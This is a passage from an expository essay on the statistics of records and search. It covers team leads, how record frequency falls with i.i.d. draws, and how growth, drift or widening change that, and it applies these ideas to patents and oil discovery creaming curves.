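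With a lognormal tail, unlike a Pareto tail, the average percentage improvement shrinks as records rise. With a standard lognormal, a new record beats an old record of 10 by an average of 4.9, or 49%, and an old record of 100 by an average of about 25, or about 25%.

### The lead of one team over another

The second-best result may come from the same team as the best, so the gap that matters to competitors is the one between the leading team's best result and the best result from any other team.

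Suppose M equal teams have together made a large number of exponential draws, and rank all the draws from the top. The leading team owns the best one. Going down from there, the gaps average 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, by Rényi's representation. The top gap always counts toward the team's lead. The next gap counts only if the team also owns the second-best draw, which has probability 1/M. The one below that counts only if it owns the top three, which has probability 1/M² once we know who owns the best. So in units of the tail's scale,

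expected team lead = 1 + 1/(2M) + 1/(3M²) + … = −M ln(1 − 1/M).

This gives 1.39 units for two teams, 1.22 for three and 1.05 for ten. As the number of teams grows, the expected lead falls towards 1 but never below it. That limit is the expected lead of the best individual draw over the second-best. Extra competitors make little difference after the first few. If every team doubles its research, the expected lead doesn't change.

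With a Pareto tail, the same calculation applies to logarithms, where one unit is 1/α. For α = 2, the leading team's best result is typically 2 times its nearest rival's when there are two teams, and 1.7 times when there are ten. (These are geometric averages, which come from averaging the logarithms.)

Economists who study mergers reached an equivalent formula through auctions. In an auction with open, rising bids, the winner pays roughly what the second-highest bidder was willing to pay, so the winner's profit is the lead. Werden and Froeb (2008), in *Unilateral Competitive Effects of Horizontal Mergers II*, represent a stronger bidder as one that takes more draws from a common distribution. If the values have a Gumbel distribution, which the best of many exponential draws approaches, then a bidder who wins a share s of auctions has an expected profit per auction of

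−ln(1 − s)

scale units, counting the auctions it loses as zero. Summing this over M equal bidders gives −M ln(1 − 1/M) again.

The formula also covers unequal teams, with s as a team's share of all draws. Suppose one laboratory makes 80% of the draws and another makes 20%. The larger laboratory is ahead 80% of the time, and its average lead when ahead is −ln(0.2)/0.8, or about 2.0 units. When the smaller laboratory is ahead, its average lead is 1.1 units. Overall, the expected lead is 1.83 units, compared with 1.39 for two equal laboratories.

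Mergers have a similar effect. If two of ten equal teams merge and keep making the same total number of draws, the best team's expected lead over the next team rises only from 1.05 to 1.07. If two of three merge, it rises from 1.22 to 1.50. These figures assume that teams draw independently from the same distribution, so they leave out any advantage from better ideas or from building on a team's own earlier success.

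### Prices depend on the same gap

*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) studies how far competition reduces markups, the amounts by which prices exceed production costs. In its main model, n firms sell products that cost the same to make. Each customer places a random value on each product and buys the one with the largest value minus price. The firms set their prices before they know any customer's values.

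If all prices are equal, a customer buys from the firm with the best of n draws. A firm that raises its price slightly loses only the customers who like another product almost as much. The wider the leads usually are, the fewer such customers there are and the higher the markup the firm can charge. The equilibrium markup is one divided by the probability density of the lead at zero. For exponential draws, this equals the average lead of one unit.

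The connection is even closer in a version of the model where firms see the quality draws before setting prices. The best firm then charges a markup equal to its lead over the second best, because with a higher one it would lose the sale to that rival. Gabaix and colleagues prove that the average markups in the two versions become proportional to each other as the number of firms grows.

They also find that the elasticity of the markup with respect to the number of firms approaches the tail index ξ, so 1% more firms change the markup by about ξ%. The expected lead in research follows the same rule when N is large and ξ is below 1, so doubling the number of draws multiplies the lead by roughly 2^ξ. The lead halves for a uniform distribution and grows by a factor of 1.41 for a Pareto tail with α = 2. For normal, exponential and lognormal draws, the factor approaches 1.

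The markup can keep changing even as its elasticity approaches zero. With normal draws it eventually falls toward zero, and with lognormal draws it grows without limit, but both changes are slow relative to the growth in the number of firms. In the normal case, going from 10 firms to 1,000 reduces the markup to 47% of its 10-firm level, and with a million firms it would still be 32% of that level. In the standard Cournot model, where firms choose how much to produce, going from 10 firms to 1,000 reduces the markup to 1% of its 10-firm level.

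Real markets offer some support. Gabaix and colleagues cite Hortaçsu and Syverson, who found that mutual funds kept markups above 1% of the money they managed in most types of investment, even where hundreds of funds competed. They also cite Bresnahan and Reiss, who found that markups in small American markets fell rapidly as the number of firms rose from one to three and then levelled off. But high fees can also persist because customers don't compare funds, or because funds differ in ways the model ignores. Gabaix and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need a model in which firms differ.

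## How often do new records appear, and does a growing field keep them coming?

With an exponential tail, the next record beats the current one by the same average amount, however much research came before. But the wait for that record grows with the number of past draws, and if the draws are i.i.d., it grows in the same way for every tail.

### One chance in n

Suppose breeders have tested nine varieties and planted a tenth. Before the harvest, each of the ten is equally likely to turn out the best, so the chance that the tenth is a record is 1/10. By the same argument, the chance that draw n is a record is

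1/n.

This requires i.i.d. draws without exact ties, but it doesn't depend on the tail of the distribution. A heavy tail can put the best variety far ahead of the others, but it can't make the tenth variety more likely than the third to be the best.

Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017) reach the same result by calculation in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*. Let u be the probability that a single draw falls below draw n. The probability that all n − 1 earlier draws fall below it is then u^(n−1). For any continuous distribution, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of u^(n−1) is 1/n.

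After a thousand varieties, for example, the next one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a record, averaged over how good the best so far might be.

Adding up the record rates gives the expected number of records in n draws:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

On average, 100 draws produce 5.19 records, 1,000 produce 7.49 and 1,000,000 produce 14.39. The last two figures are also the expected best values of 1,000 and 1,000,000 exponential draws, because each exponential record exceeds the previous one by an average of one unit.

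Most people expect many more records than this. Glick's 1978 survey, *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, describes even mathematicians' guesses for long sequences as extravagant. Glick tested the formula on 65 years of Vancouver rainfall, with a separate series for each month. The expected number of records in 65 draws is 4.76. Glick counted record highs and record lows, reading each series both forwards and backwards, and the 48 counts averaged 4.77.

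The formula also has a practical use at forestry laboratories, where Glick first became interested in it. To find the weakest of 1,000 boards, a technician can load each board only up to the lowest load that has broken one so far. A board then breaks only if it is weaker than every board before it, so on average, seven or eight of the thousand break.

### Why the expected wait is infinite

Records in i.i.d. draws are independent events, so a record on the tenth draw doesn't change the chance of one on the twentieth.

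To check this, split the event that both are records into three parts. The tenth draw must be the best of the first ten, which has probability 1/10. The twentieth must be the best of the second ten, also 1/10. And the best of all twenty must lie in the second ten, which has probability 1/2. These three events are independent, so their joint probability is 1/200, exactly 1/10 × 1/20. A field that has gone a long time without a record is therefore not "due" for one. (The size of the current record does matter to anyone who knows it, since a very high record is harder to beat.)

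After n draws, the chance that the next k bring no record is the chance that the best of all n + k draws is among the first n:

n/(n + k).

So the field has an even chance of having to at least double its total number of draws before it sees another record, and one chance in ten of having to multiply the total by at least ten. These probabilities fall so slowly for larger multiples that the expected wait is infinite, as Chandler proved in 1952. Most waits are much shorter than that suggests, because the infinite average comes from rare searches in which an early draw was so lucky that almost nothing can beat it.

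Krug points out in *Records in a changing world* that when a record occurs late in a sequence, the previous record came on average about halfway through the sequence up to that point, but the expected time of the next record is infinite.

Typical waits are more informative. In Glick's figures, the median wait is 4 draws between the second record and the third, 69 between the fifth and the sixth, and 1,316 between the eighth and the ninth. With each new record, the median wait becomes about 2.7 times as long. A field that makes the same number of draws every year can expect about five record years in its first century and fewer than one in its second.

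### More searchers every year

Draws in most fields don't arrive at a constant rate, because the number of researchers changes. Yang adapted the theory to this case in 1975 while trying to explain why Olympic records fall so often. In Yang's model, each period brings a new batch of i.i.d. draws. All draws are still equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that a period contains a record is

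this period's draws ÷ all draws so far.

If the batches grow by a factor a each period, then last period's batch was 1/a times the current one, the batch before that 1/a², and so on. After many periods the total is the current batch multiplied by 1 + 1/a + 1/a² + …, which equals a/(a − 1). The record rate therefore settles at

(a − 1)/a

and stays there. The expected wait is now finite, at a/(a − 1) periods.

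| Draws per year grow by | Share of years with a record | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 51 years |
| 4% | 3.8% | 26 years |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11 years |
| 50% | 33% | 3 years |
| 100% | 50% | 2 years |

A growing field keeps setting records, but they become rarer once it stops growing. Suppose a field has made the same number of draws every year for 20 years. Its chance of a record in the next year is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it doubles its staff, and so its draws, the chance rises to 2/22, or 9.1%. By the 20th year at the larger size, the chance has fallen to 3.3%, compared with 2.5% if the field had never expanded. The larger field has better results, but it doesn't break its own records much more often.

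A period can also contain several records. The expected number of records in n draws is about ln n, so multiplying the number of draws by a factor k adds about ln k records. A doubling adds 0.69 records on average, and half of all doublings add none.

Yang estimated that the population of potential Olympic competitors grew by a factor of 1.08 from one Games to the next. That gives a record rate of 0.08/1.08, or about 7%, which is one record per event every 13 or 14 Games. Olympic records fall far more often than that, so Yang concluded that population growth could not explain them.

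### What sports records show

The record for running a mile is another example, with a longer series. In *Record Breaking and Temporal Clustering*, Toxvaerd (2005) counts 48 occasions between 1852 and 2005 when a runner beat the record or, in two cases, tied it. That is about one every three years. It would take more than 10^19 i.i.d. draws to produce that many records on average.

Few other sports are as clear, because nobody knows how many attempts athletes made. *Survival Analysis of the Men’s 100 Meter Dash Record* deals with this by adjusting the number of attempts, for instance by letting it grow geometrically, so that the theory of i.i.d. records can fit the data. This is sensible for forecasting, which is the paper's aim. But if analysts choose the number of attempts to match the records, they can no longer use the records to tell whether runners got better.

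Another test uses the sizes of the records. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, point out that records improve over time even if athletes' abilities stay the same. To test whether records improved by more than chance would produce, they compared track and field results with independent draws from a single normal distribution. They could not rule out constant ability in 50% to 80% of events, according to Wergen (2012) in *Records in stochastic processes*.

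Mile records also come in clusters. Runners broke the record six times between 1942 and 1945, then not again until Roger Bannister ran the first mile under four minutes in 1954. John Landy beat Bannister's time seven weeks later. If attempts grew steadily, as in Yang's model, records would eventually arrive at a constant rate and independently of one another. Toxvaerd tested whether records were spread evenly over time and rejected this for the mile, the marathon, the long jump and the one-hour cycling record. The test is somewhat too likely to reject an even spread, because Toxvaerd chose the length of the suspected clusters after looking at the data.

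Toxvaerd's explanation is that athletes take the standing record as the limit of what is possible. When someone breaks it, the others try harder, which improves the whole distribution of results for a while. Landy said afterwards that there had seemed to be a barrier at four minutes, and that Bannister's run changed his mind. If Toxvaerd is right, one athlete's success affects the next athlete's result, so the draws are not independent.

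### When the distribution itself improves

Records appear more often if the average result rises over time. Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, study sequences in which every period adds a constant amount to the result, and use times for the 400 and 800 metres as examples. If the distribution has a finite average, the record rate settles at a constant level above zero, because old records no longer get harder to beat as time passes. They had introduced the model two years earlier for independent draws.

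That level is usually difficult to calculate, but it is simple for the Gumbel distribution. If b is the scale of the distribution, the record rate tends to

1 − e^(−c/b).

New records appear in 9.5% of periods when the drift per period is a tenth of the scale, and in 63% when the drift equals the scale.

The best of a large batch of exponential draws has a Gumbel distribution, and multiplying the size of the batch by a shifts that distribution up by b ln a. Putting c = b ln a into the formula gives 1 − 1/a, which is Yang's (a − 1)/a. With an exponential tail, a field whose number of researchers grows by 10% a year and a field whose methods improve by the equivalent amount break records equally often, so we can't tell from the dates of the records which of the two is happening.

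Even a slow upward drift can noticeably increase the number of records. Wergen describes a study with Krug of daily maximum temperatures at 202 European weather stations from 1975 to 2005. Temperatures rose by only about 0.015 standard deviations a year, but there were around 40% more heat records than would be expected in a stable climate.

Research often has this kind of drift because people build on earlier results. AI agents working on three tasks found 45 improvements to training recipes in 1,197 trials. I.i.d. draws would have produced at most about 20 records on average, so the agents probably benefited from drift.

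Once the distribution starts to drift upward, the number of records depends on its tail. While the total drift is still small, the extra chance of a record it creates shrinks over time for heavy tails, stays constant for the exponential and grows for bounded tails. With a heavy tail, the record is soon so far above the average that a small rise in the average hardly makes a new record more likely. When results have an upper limit, many of them lie just below the record, so the same rise carries a large share of new draws past it.

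Wergen describes a test for heavy tails that Franke and colleagues based on this effect. They shuffle a set of measurements, add an artificial drift, and count how often two measurements in a row are both records. If this happens more often than it would if the two events were independent, the tail is probably heavier than exponential. The test can work with fewer than 64 measurements, which helps in a field where results are scarce. When Wergen wrote, nobody had yet compared it thoroughly with standard methods.

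### When the distribution widens

Research can also become more varied without improving on average, as sugarcane breeding did when breeders learned to make cane flower. Krug (2007) calculated how many records appear when the width of the distribution grows as n^w, where n is the number of draws, and found that the number depends on the distribution's tail.

| Tail | Expected records, for large n | A million draws, with w = 1 |
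|---|---|---|
| Heavy | (1 + wα) ln n | about 41, if α = 2 |
| Exponential | (w/2)(ln n)² | about 95 |
| Bounded | proportional to n^(1/(ν + 1)) | about 2,500, if uniform |

In the last row, the tail function falls near the upper limit as the distance from the limit to the power ν. For the uniform distribution ν is 1, so the number of records grows as √n. Without widening, a million draws would give about 14 records in all three cases. Normal draws follow the same (ln n)² law as exponential ones, but with a different constant. The figures in the table are approximate, and Krug found in simulations that the formula for the exponential can be noticeably off even for long sequences.

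In the table, widening the distribution yields fewer new records with a heavy tail than with a bounded one, even though heavy tails produce the largest results. A heavy tail has usually produced a very large record already, and a somewhat wider distribution doesn't bring many new draws up to that level. With a bounded tail, all the old results lie below the old limit. Widening raises the limit, and any draw above the old limit beats the old record.

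However, widening doesn't explain the clusters in the mile record. In Krug's simulations with uniform and exponential draws, records came at more regular intervals than independent events would.

In research, then, the thinner the tail, the more new records depend on new methods. A field with a thin or bounded tail and fixed methods will soon produce few records, then a burst of them when somebody finds a way to make more varied attempts. The overshoot formulas imply that many of those records will be small.

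### Patents as records

Economists have used record rates to interpret patent counts. Kortum assumed that inventors patent an idea when it improves on the best existing one for some product, so each patent is a record. If the cumulative number of draws for each product grows at a rate g, each product gets g records a year on average. With a million products and g at 4%, there would be 40,000 patents a year, however many researchers there are.

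A constant flow of new records matches the roughly 40,000 patents that American inventors received in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. This flow doesn't depend on Kortum's Pareto tail, because steady growth in the number of draws produces it under any tail.

In Jones's model, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so adds 0.69 records per product on average. The number of patents each year is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients researchers add that year, and it rises with the number of researchers. In the simplest version, patents per researcher stay constant.

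Patent counts since 1985 look much more like Jones's prediction. The American patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019. Of these, 186,000 were of American origin, up from the earlier 40,000. That is a more than fourfold rise in 34 years, after seven decades with little overall change. *Recipes and Economic Growth* argues that total patents are more relevant, since a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Jones calculates that, in Kortum's model, the rise in total patents would imply that economic growth had become eight times as fast, which has not happened.

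Patent counts from 1985 and 2019 may not be comparable, though. Jones acknowledges that legal reforms may have changed what inventors patent. If inventors now patent ideas they once would not have, the true rate of new records could have stayed constant. Foreign companies may also apply for American patents more often than they used to, without having more ideas.

Jones's first reply is that patenting was already rising before most of the legal changes. Between 1950 and 1990, the number of patents fell in only 8 of 129 technology classes, among them leather and railways, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6% a year. These counts include foreign inventors, which helps explain why they rose while the American series stayed flat.

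The other reply counts "breakthrough" patents. Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy used machine learning to find patents whose text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Inventors would presumably have patented such ideas under either legal regime. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

That rise was very uneven. Breakthroughs increased until the late 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002. The level period fits Kortum's model better than Jones's, and the steep rise afterwards coincides with the legal changes and the spread of computers. Breakthroughs outside computers and electronics still grew by 2.0% a year after 1950, compared with 3.9% for all fields. Jones concedes that delays and measurement errors must matter, because economic growth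 was much steadier than any of these series.

Even if patent counts measured useful inventions perfectly, they would not measure records in the model's sense, because patent law requires an invention to be new and not obvious, but not to work better than everything before it. The first version of any product is also automatically a record, and each product then has its own sequence of improvements. If the number of products in the economy doubles, the flow of patents doubles too, even if the tail is Pareto and improvements are as large as ever. The fast growth of patents in computing could therefore reflect a growing number of products just as easily as a thin tail. Telling the two apart would require following a single product or task for a long time and measuring both how often its record was broken and by how much.

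## What happens when the pool of discoveries is fixed and gets used up?

Oil exploration provides the kind of long data series that patent counts can't. In many regions, geologists know when companies drilled each exploratory well, what it found and roughly how large the find was. Oil discoveries aren't i.i.d. draws, however, because a region holds a fixed number of fields and each can be discovered only once, so every find leaves fewer for the next search.

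The size of the largest undiscovered field can't increase as drilling continues. How fast it falls depends mostly on whether searchers tend to find the big fields first.

### Creaming curves

A creaming curve plots the total volume of oil and gas found so far against the number of wildcat wells, which test whether a possible deposit contains petroleum. The name comes from skimming the cream off milk. The steeper the curve, the more each well found on average.

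Norwegian Petroleum's *Exploration activity* shows the curve for the Norwegian part of the North Sea, where companies have drilled 859 wildcats since 1966. It jumps at the Statfjord field in 1974 and again at Troll in 1979, then levels off. For Norway's whole continental shelf, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Resource Report Exploration 2018* (2018) calculates that companies had found about 70% of the proven resources by 1990. *Assessing Undiscovered Reserve Potential* reports a similar pattern across the 13 oil provinces it compares. Large fields came first, followed by smaller but significant ones and then numerous small ones, whether exploration lasted ten years or more than sixty.

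A discovery curve can flatten because wells find oil less often or because the discoveries get smaller. In Norway it flattened because the discoveries got smaller. Between 2010 and 2024, 468 wildcat wells led to 229 discoveries, a success rate of about half, which is high by international standards.

However, part of the bend in the Norwegian curve appears because the curve uses current estimates of each field's size, and the estimates for old fields have had decades to grow. Ekofisk, Oseberg and Statfjord all produced more than their owners originally assumed, according to energy-pedia's *Production outpaces resource growth on the NCS* (2026). Estimates for some recent finds may also be higher in thirty years, although the directorate expects less growth from newer fields because companies understood them better from the start.

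### Why the large fields come first

A large field covers more ground, so a well is more likely to hit it. Arps and Roberts turned this into a model in 1958, as Kaufman (1992), in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, recounts. They studied the Denver-Julesburg Basin, where most deposits are hard to identify with seismic surveys, so the area of a field is a natural guide to how easily drillers will find it. They sorted fields into size classes and treated each class separately. In the usual form of the model, the chance that w wells have found a field of area a, in a basin of area B, is

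1 − e^(−c·a·w/B).

Here c measures how much better the drillers do than they would by choosing sites at random. If c is 2, then 500 wells have a 63% chance of finding a field that covers a thousandth of the basin, but only a 10% chance of finding one a tenth as large.

In 1975 Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt replaced the size classes with a single pool of all the fields. In their model, the chance that a field is found next equals its size divided by the total size of all the fields still unfound. Bloomfield and colleagues generalized this in 1979 by raising each size to a power β. At β = 0, every remaining field is equally likely to be found next. At β = 1, the chances are proportional to size, and as β becomes very large, the fields are found in strict order from largest to smallest.

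Suppose a basin contains five fields of sizes 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3, which add up to 100. With β = 1, those sizes are also the percentage chances of being found first. The first discovery therefore has an average size of

0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.07 × 7 + 0.03 × 3 = 34.1.

If the field of 50 is found first, the other four add up to 50, so the field of 25 has an even chance of being next. If the field of 3 is found first, the others add up to 97, so the largest has a 52% chance of being next. Averaging over every possible order gives the expected size of each discovery.

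| | 1st find | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| β = 1 | 34.1 | 27.6 | 20.3 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Running total, β = 1 | 34 | 62 | 82 | 94 | 100 |

The last row is a small creaming curve. After three finds, the largest field remains undiscovered only 5% of the time, compared with 40% at β = 0. But the fields are found in strict order from largest to smallest only 10.5% of the time, so finding a large field after a smaller one is no evidence against the model.

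The horizontal axis here shows the number of discoveries, whereas a real curve is plotted against the number of wells drilled, including dry ones. The real curve usually bends more because a well is less likely to find a field when fewer are left.

The telephone model from the calculation of the lead also applies here. If each field has a phone that receives calls at a rate of size^β, the order in which the phones first ring has the same probabilities as the order of discovery. Gordon proved a result of this kind for oil in 1983. We can therefore treat each field's discovery as a separate random event, even though only one field can be discovered next.

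### A rival explanation for the same curve

Meisner and Demirmen's creaming method (1981) treats the pool as so large that drilling hardly depletes it. As Kaufman describes the model, β declines as exploration proceeds. Early on, geologists choose prospects that are much larger than average. After many wells, their choices are a poorer guide to size, and the chance of success can also change.

The method assumes that field sizes are lognormal. If ln(size) has mean μ and variance σ², and drillers find fields with a probability proportional to size^β, then the logarithms of the sizes they find have mean

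μ + βσ².

Meisner and Demirmen assume that β falls by the same amount with every wildcat well. The average logarithm of the size of a find therefore falls along a straight line, which forecasters can extend. With σ = 1.5, the typical find becomes 9.5 times smaller as β falls from 1 to 0.

The line can't continue forever, because β would become negative, which would mean drillers were avoiding the large fields. *Creaming*, a working paper on the mature part of the Norwegian shelf, instead uses a creaming factor that decays exponentially, and reports a good fit to the data.

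It is hard to tell from the curve alone whether drilling has used up most of the large fields or geologists have only lost the ability to pick them out. The two explanations imply very different amounts of remaining oil, because in the second case nearly as many large fields are left as before.

### A large find after forty years

Around 2009, GEO ExPro's *Where Giants Roam* reported that record exploration in Norway had led to many discoveries, "but few of any size." The Norwegian authorities still expected large finds, but in areas that companies had not explored much.

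In 2010 a wildcat well found Johan Sverdrup, the fifth-largest discovery ever made on the Norwegian shelf, in a part of the North Sea that companies had explored since the mid-1960s. Statoil first estimated that its side of the discovery held 200 to 400 million barrels. In August 2011, NewsInEnglish.no's *Statoil finds more oil in North Sea* (2011) reported up to 1.2 billion barrels for the two connected parts. The directorate's 2018 figure for the whole field was about 400 million cubic metres of oil equivalent, or 2.5 billion barrels.

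Companies made 257 discoveries on the shelf between 2000 and 2017. Johan Sverdrup alone accounted for 24% of the volume, while the 175 smallest discoveries together accounted for 14%. It was nearly sixty times as large as the average discovery made after it, between 2011 and 2017, which was about 7 million cubic metres.

If the whole North Sea were one pool with β = 1, a field that large would probably have been found before that many wells had been drilled. More plausibly, the North Sea contains several pools. Geologists divide a region into plays, groups of possible deposits with a common geological history, and energy-pedia reports that the authorities considered Johan Sverdrup to be outside the most established ones. More finds followed nearby. In 2011 a well on the same geological high produced oil from cracked bedrock, which, according to GEO ExPro, established another new play.

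The restart in the North Sea was brief, and growth there has been moderate since. Across the whole shelf, the 21 discoveries of 2025 total 67 million cubic metres, about a sixth the size of the Johan Sverdrup field. In August 2026, the authorities warned that recent discoveries were too small to replace what existing fields produce.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts from discovery models have worked best within a single, well-defined kind of deposit. In *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, Drew, Schuenemeyer and Root (1980) tested a version of the Arps–Roberts model on the Denver basin. Given only the wells and discoveries from before 1956, the model accurately predicted how the discoveries of 1956 to 1974 would divide between large and small fields.

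Estimates for whole countries have been much less stable. The American government's estimate of undiscovered oil fell by about 33% between its 1981 and 1989 assessments, and its estimate of undiscovered gas fell by 41%. The 1989 assessment used a statistical method for about 250 plays, but according to a review Kaufman cites, the method had been checked against the history of only one play.

In 2010, the year the Johan Sverdrup oil field was discovered, Norway's petroleum directorate lowered its estimate of what remained to be found in the North Sea, mainly because it expected less gas. By 2018 it had raised its estimate for the whole Norwegian shelf by 37%, to 4 billion cubic metres, after mapping part of the northern Barents Sea. It gave a 90% range of 2.3 to 6.2 billion.

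Even such ranges can be too narrow. Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith (2016), in *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?*, examine a procedure used in official Canadian and American systems. It estimates the sizes of the fields in a play, ranks them from largest to smallest, and matches each known field to a rank. If the largest known field seems to fit second place better than first, the procedure treats the largest field as undiscovered. This matching does not account for drillers' tendency to find large fields early, and Schuenemeyer and colleagues show that it understates the uncertainty in the remaining total.

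The worst forecasting failures happen when what counts as a deposit changes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Declining Oil Giants Significant Contributors to U.S. Production* looked at discoveries up to 1993 and found that companies had discovered half of the major American fields by 1935 and 80% by 1950. It concluded that another major discovery in the contiguous United States was very unlikely. In 2016, government geologists estimated that the Wolfcamp shale in West Texas held 20 billion barrels of oil (Hersher, 2016, *USGS Announces Largest Oil And Gas Deposit Ever Assessed In U.S*). The earlier forecast may still be right about ordinary fields. Shale became worth drilling only once companies combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, so a curve of past discoveries could not have included it.

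### How fast does the largest remaining discovery shrink?

The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration and is not an estimate for any real field of research. Like this calculation, *Size Distribution and Dynamics of Oil and Gas Field Discoveries* combines a Pareto distribution, cut off at a maximum size, with a filter, which in the paper describes how companies explore.

Let the number of discoveries larger than s be C·s^(−α), and let searchers find each one at a rate proportional to their effort times s^β. Measure total effort E in units that give a discovery of size 1 an average wait of one unit. A discovery of size s then escapes with probability e^(−E·s^β), and the expected number still unfound above size x is

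αC ∫ s^(−α−1) e^(−E·s^β) ds, from x to infinity.

The typical largest remaining discovery is the x at which this number equals one. The table uses 1,000 discoveries of size 1 or more and α = 2, so the typical largest discovery is about 31.6 before any have been made. The number of discoveries left is in brackets.

| Total effort | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 (1,000) | 31.6 (1,000) | 31.6 (1,000) |
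| 0.1 | 12.5 (833) | 30.1 (905) | 31.6 (936) |
| 1 | 3.4 (219) | 19.2 (368) | 31.3 (528) |
| 3 | 1.6 (18) | 7.1 (50) | 30.6 (178) |
| 10 | probably none | probably none | 28.1 (20) |

With β = 1, searchers have made only a sixth of the discoveries at an effort of 0.1, but the largest one left is already 60% smaller than the largest at the start. For any positive β, almost everything well above E^(−1/β) has been found, so the largest remaining discovery shrinks roughly in proportion to E^(−1/β). The decline is somewhat slower than that because searchers miss a few large ones by chance. For example, raising the effort from 1 to 2 reduces the largest from 3.4 to 2.1.

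With β = 0 there is an exact formula,

C^(1/α) · e^(−E/α).

Each unit of effort leaves the same fraction of the pool, whatever the sizes, so the remainder is just a smaller random sample. Halving the largest takes 1.4 units of effort when α = 2 and 6.9 when α = 10, since with the thinner tail many discoveries are nearly as large as the largest. (If the pool continued far below size 1, this exponential decline would eventually overtake the one for β = 1, where small discoveries are the hard ones to find.)

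With β = −1, an effort of 10 uncovers 980 of the 1,000 discoveries but few of the largest. A discovery of size 31.6 takes an average of 31.6 units of effort to find. Someone who only counted discoveries would think the field was nearly finished, even though some of its most valuable results were still to come.

The Pareto shape matters here too, and geologists dispute it even for oil. Kaufman describes more than 2,500 deposits in western Canada whose sizes follow a lognormal, except for the very largest and smallest. Davis and Chang found that the best-fitting Pareto predicted far too many large fields in two American regions. A lognormal pool has fewer extreme discoveries to use up, but β affects the order of discovery in the same way.

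### What is β for ideas?

For oil, researchers can estimate β from the order in which companies found fields of known sizes. No one seems to have made such an estimate for ideas, and there are reasonable arguments for both a positive and a negative β.

Big improvements are easier to notice than small ones. A change that halves the time needed to train a model shows up in a single run, while one that saves 1% can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Researchers also prefer problems where they expect large improvements. The agent that redesigned an image classifier made most of its gain with its first change, as we would expect if β is positive, though the ceiling on accuracy also limited the gains from later changes.

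If nobody can guess the size of an improvement before trying it, β should be near zero. Sugarcane breeders who sowed seedlings from random crossings were in roughly that position.

But β also depends on how hard an idea is to carry out. A large improvement may require years of development, expensive equipment or an approach that most researchers consider a waste of time. If these obstacles grow with the size of the improvement faster than the incentives do, β is negative. This seems most likely where researchers have short grants and need to publish often.

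Probably no single β describes a whole field of research. Adelman and colleagues found in 1983 that when analysts combine two or more oil plays, the estimated β can be badly wrong for each play. Combining research adjustments that take an afternoon with projects that take a decade would presumably cause the same problem.

The sizes of successive discoveries still provide a partial test. In a fixed pool, they tend to fall if β is positive and rise if it is negative. If β = 0, the average size stays level while discoveries become less frequent. So a field whose discoveries aren't getting smaller may still be using up its largest ones, which would show in a falling rate of discovery.

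### When new tools refill the pool

The largest field in the Gulf of Mexico was a late discovery. The *2016 GOMR Reserves Tables* from BOEM, the American agency that oversees offshore energy, rank 1,315 fields there. Companies found the second-largest, with 805 million barrels of oil equivalent, in 1971 in 248 feet of water. They found the largest, Mars-Ursa, with 2.1 billion barrels, in 1989 in 3,343 feet of water. Companies were not yet producing oil from such depths in 1971, so it is more accurate to say that deep-water technology opened a second pool than that drillers missed the largest field in a single pool for decades.

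The same has happened worldwide. *Trends and Predictions for Giant Oil and Gas Field Discoveries, 2000–2019* counts 1,063 giant fields discovered since 1868. About 185 of them were found from 2000 to 2014, roughly three quarters of those offshore. On land, Marketplace (2016) reported that the Permian Basin of West Texas boomed in 1923, slumped in the 1960s and was booming again by 2016. Davis and Chang had already objected to testing discovery models on the basin, because companies kept opening deeper layers while the shallow ones matured.

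New instruments, data and theories can do the same for research. Suppose that each year adds c·s^(−α) new discoveries larger than s, and that researchers supply the same effort e every year. At each size, the stock of unfound discoveries grows until finds balance additions. The number left above s is then

αc / ((α + β)e) · s^(−(α+β)),

as long as α + β is positive. The pool never empties, and its tail has the exponent α + β instead of α. When β is positive, the discoveries still waiting have a thinner tail than the ones that arrive, because researchers quickly pick off the large ones.

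Doubling the annual effort multiplies the typical size of the largest remaining discovery by 2^(−1/(α+β)). With α = 2, that is a permanent reduction of 21% if β = 1 and 29% if β = 0. At β = −1 the reduction is 50%, but the largest discoveries then remain unmade for so long that the balance could take centuries to establish. If new tools also arrive twice as fast, the typical size of the largest remaining discovery doesn't change.

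Rasmusen (1987), in *Excessive Productive Search*, argues that too many people may search, using a model in which workers look for good jobs in a limited pool that new openings keep refilling. Whoever takes a good job makes the others search longer but isn't affected by the delay, so a tax on searching can leave workers better off overall. Rasmusen suggests innovations and minerals as other applications. The model omits an opposite effect in research, where a published discovery often helps other people find the next one, much as the record of earlier attempts helped the AI agents that worked on training recipes.

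## What happens when improvements have an upper limit?

In a fixed pool, the largest remaining discovery gets smaller over time because each discovery can be made only once. An upper limit has a similar effect even if draws don't use anything up. The distance between the best result so far and the limit, called the shortfall here, is the most that a new record can add, and it falls with every record.

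### How fast the best draw approaches the limit

Suppose the upper limit is 1 and the probability that a result exceeds x is (1 − x)^ν, the form Krug uses for bounded tails. Near-perfect results are rarer when ν is larger. The uniform distribution has ν = 1. A machine with four parts has ν = 4 if each part has an independent defect drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the machine's performance is 1 minus its largest defect. Its performance exceeds 0.9 only if all four defects are below 0.1, which happens on average once in 10,000 draws.

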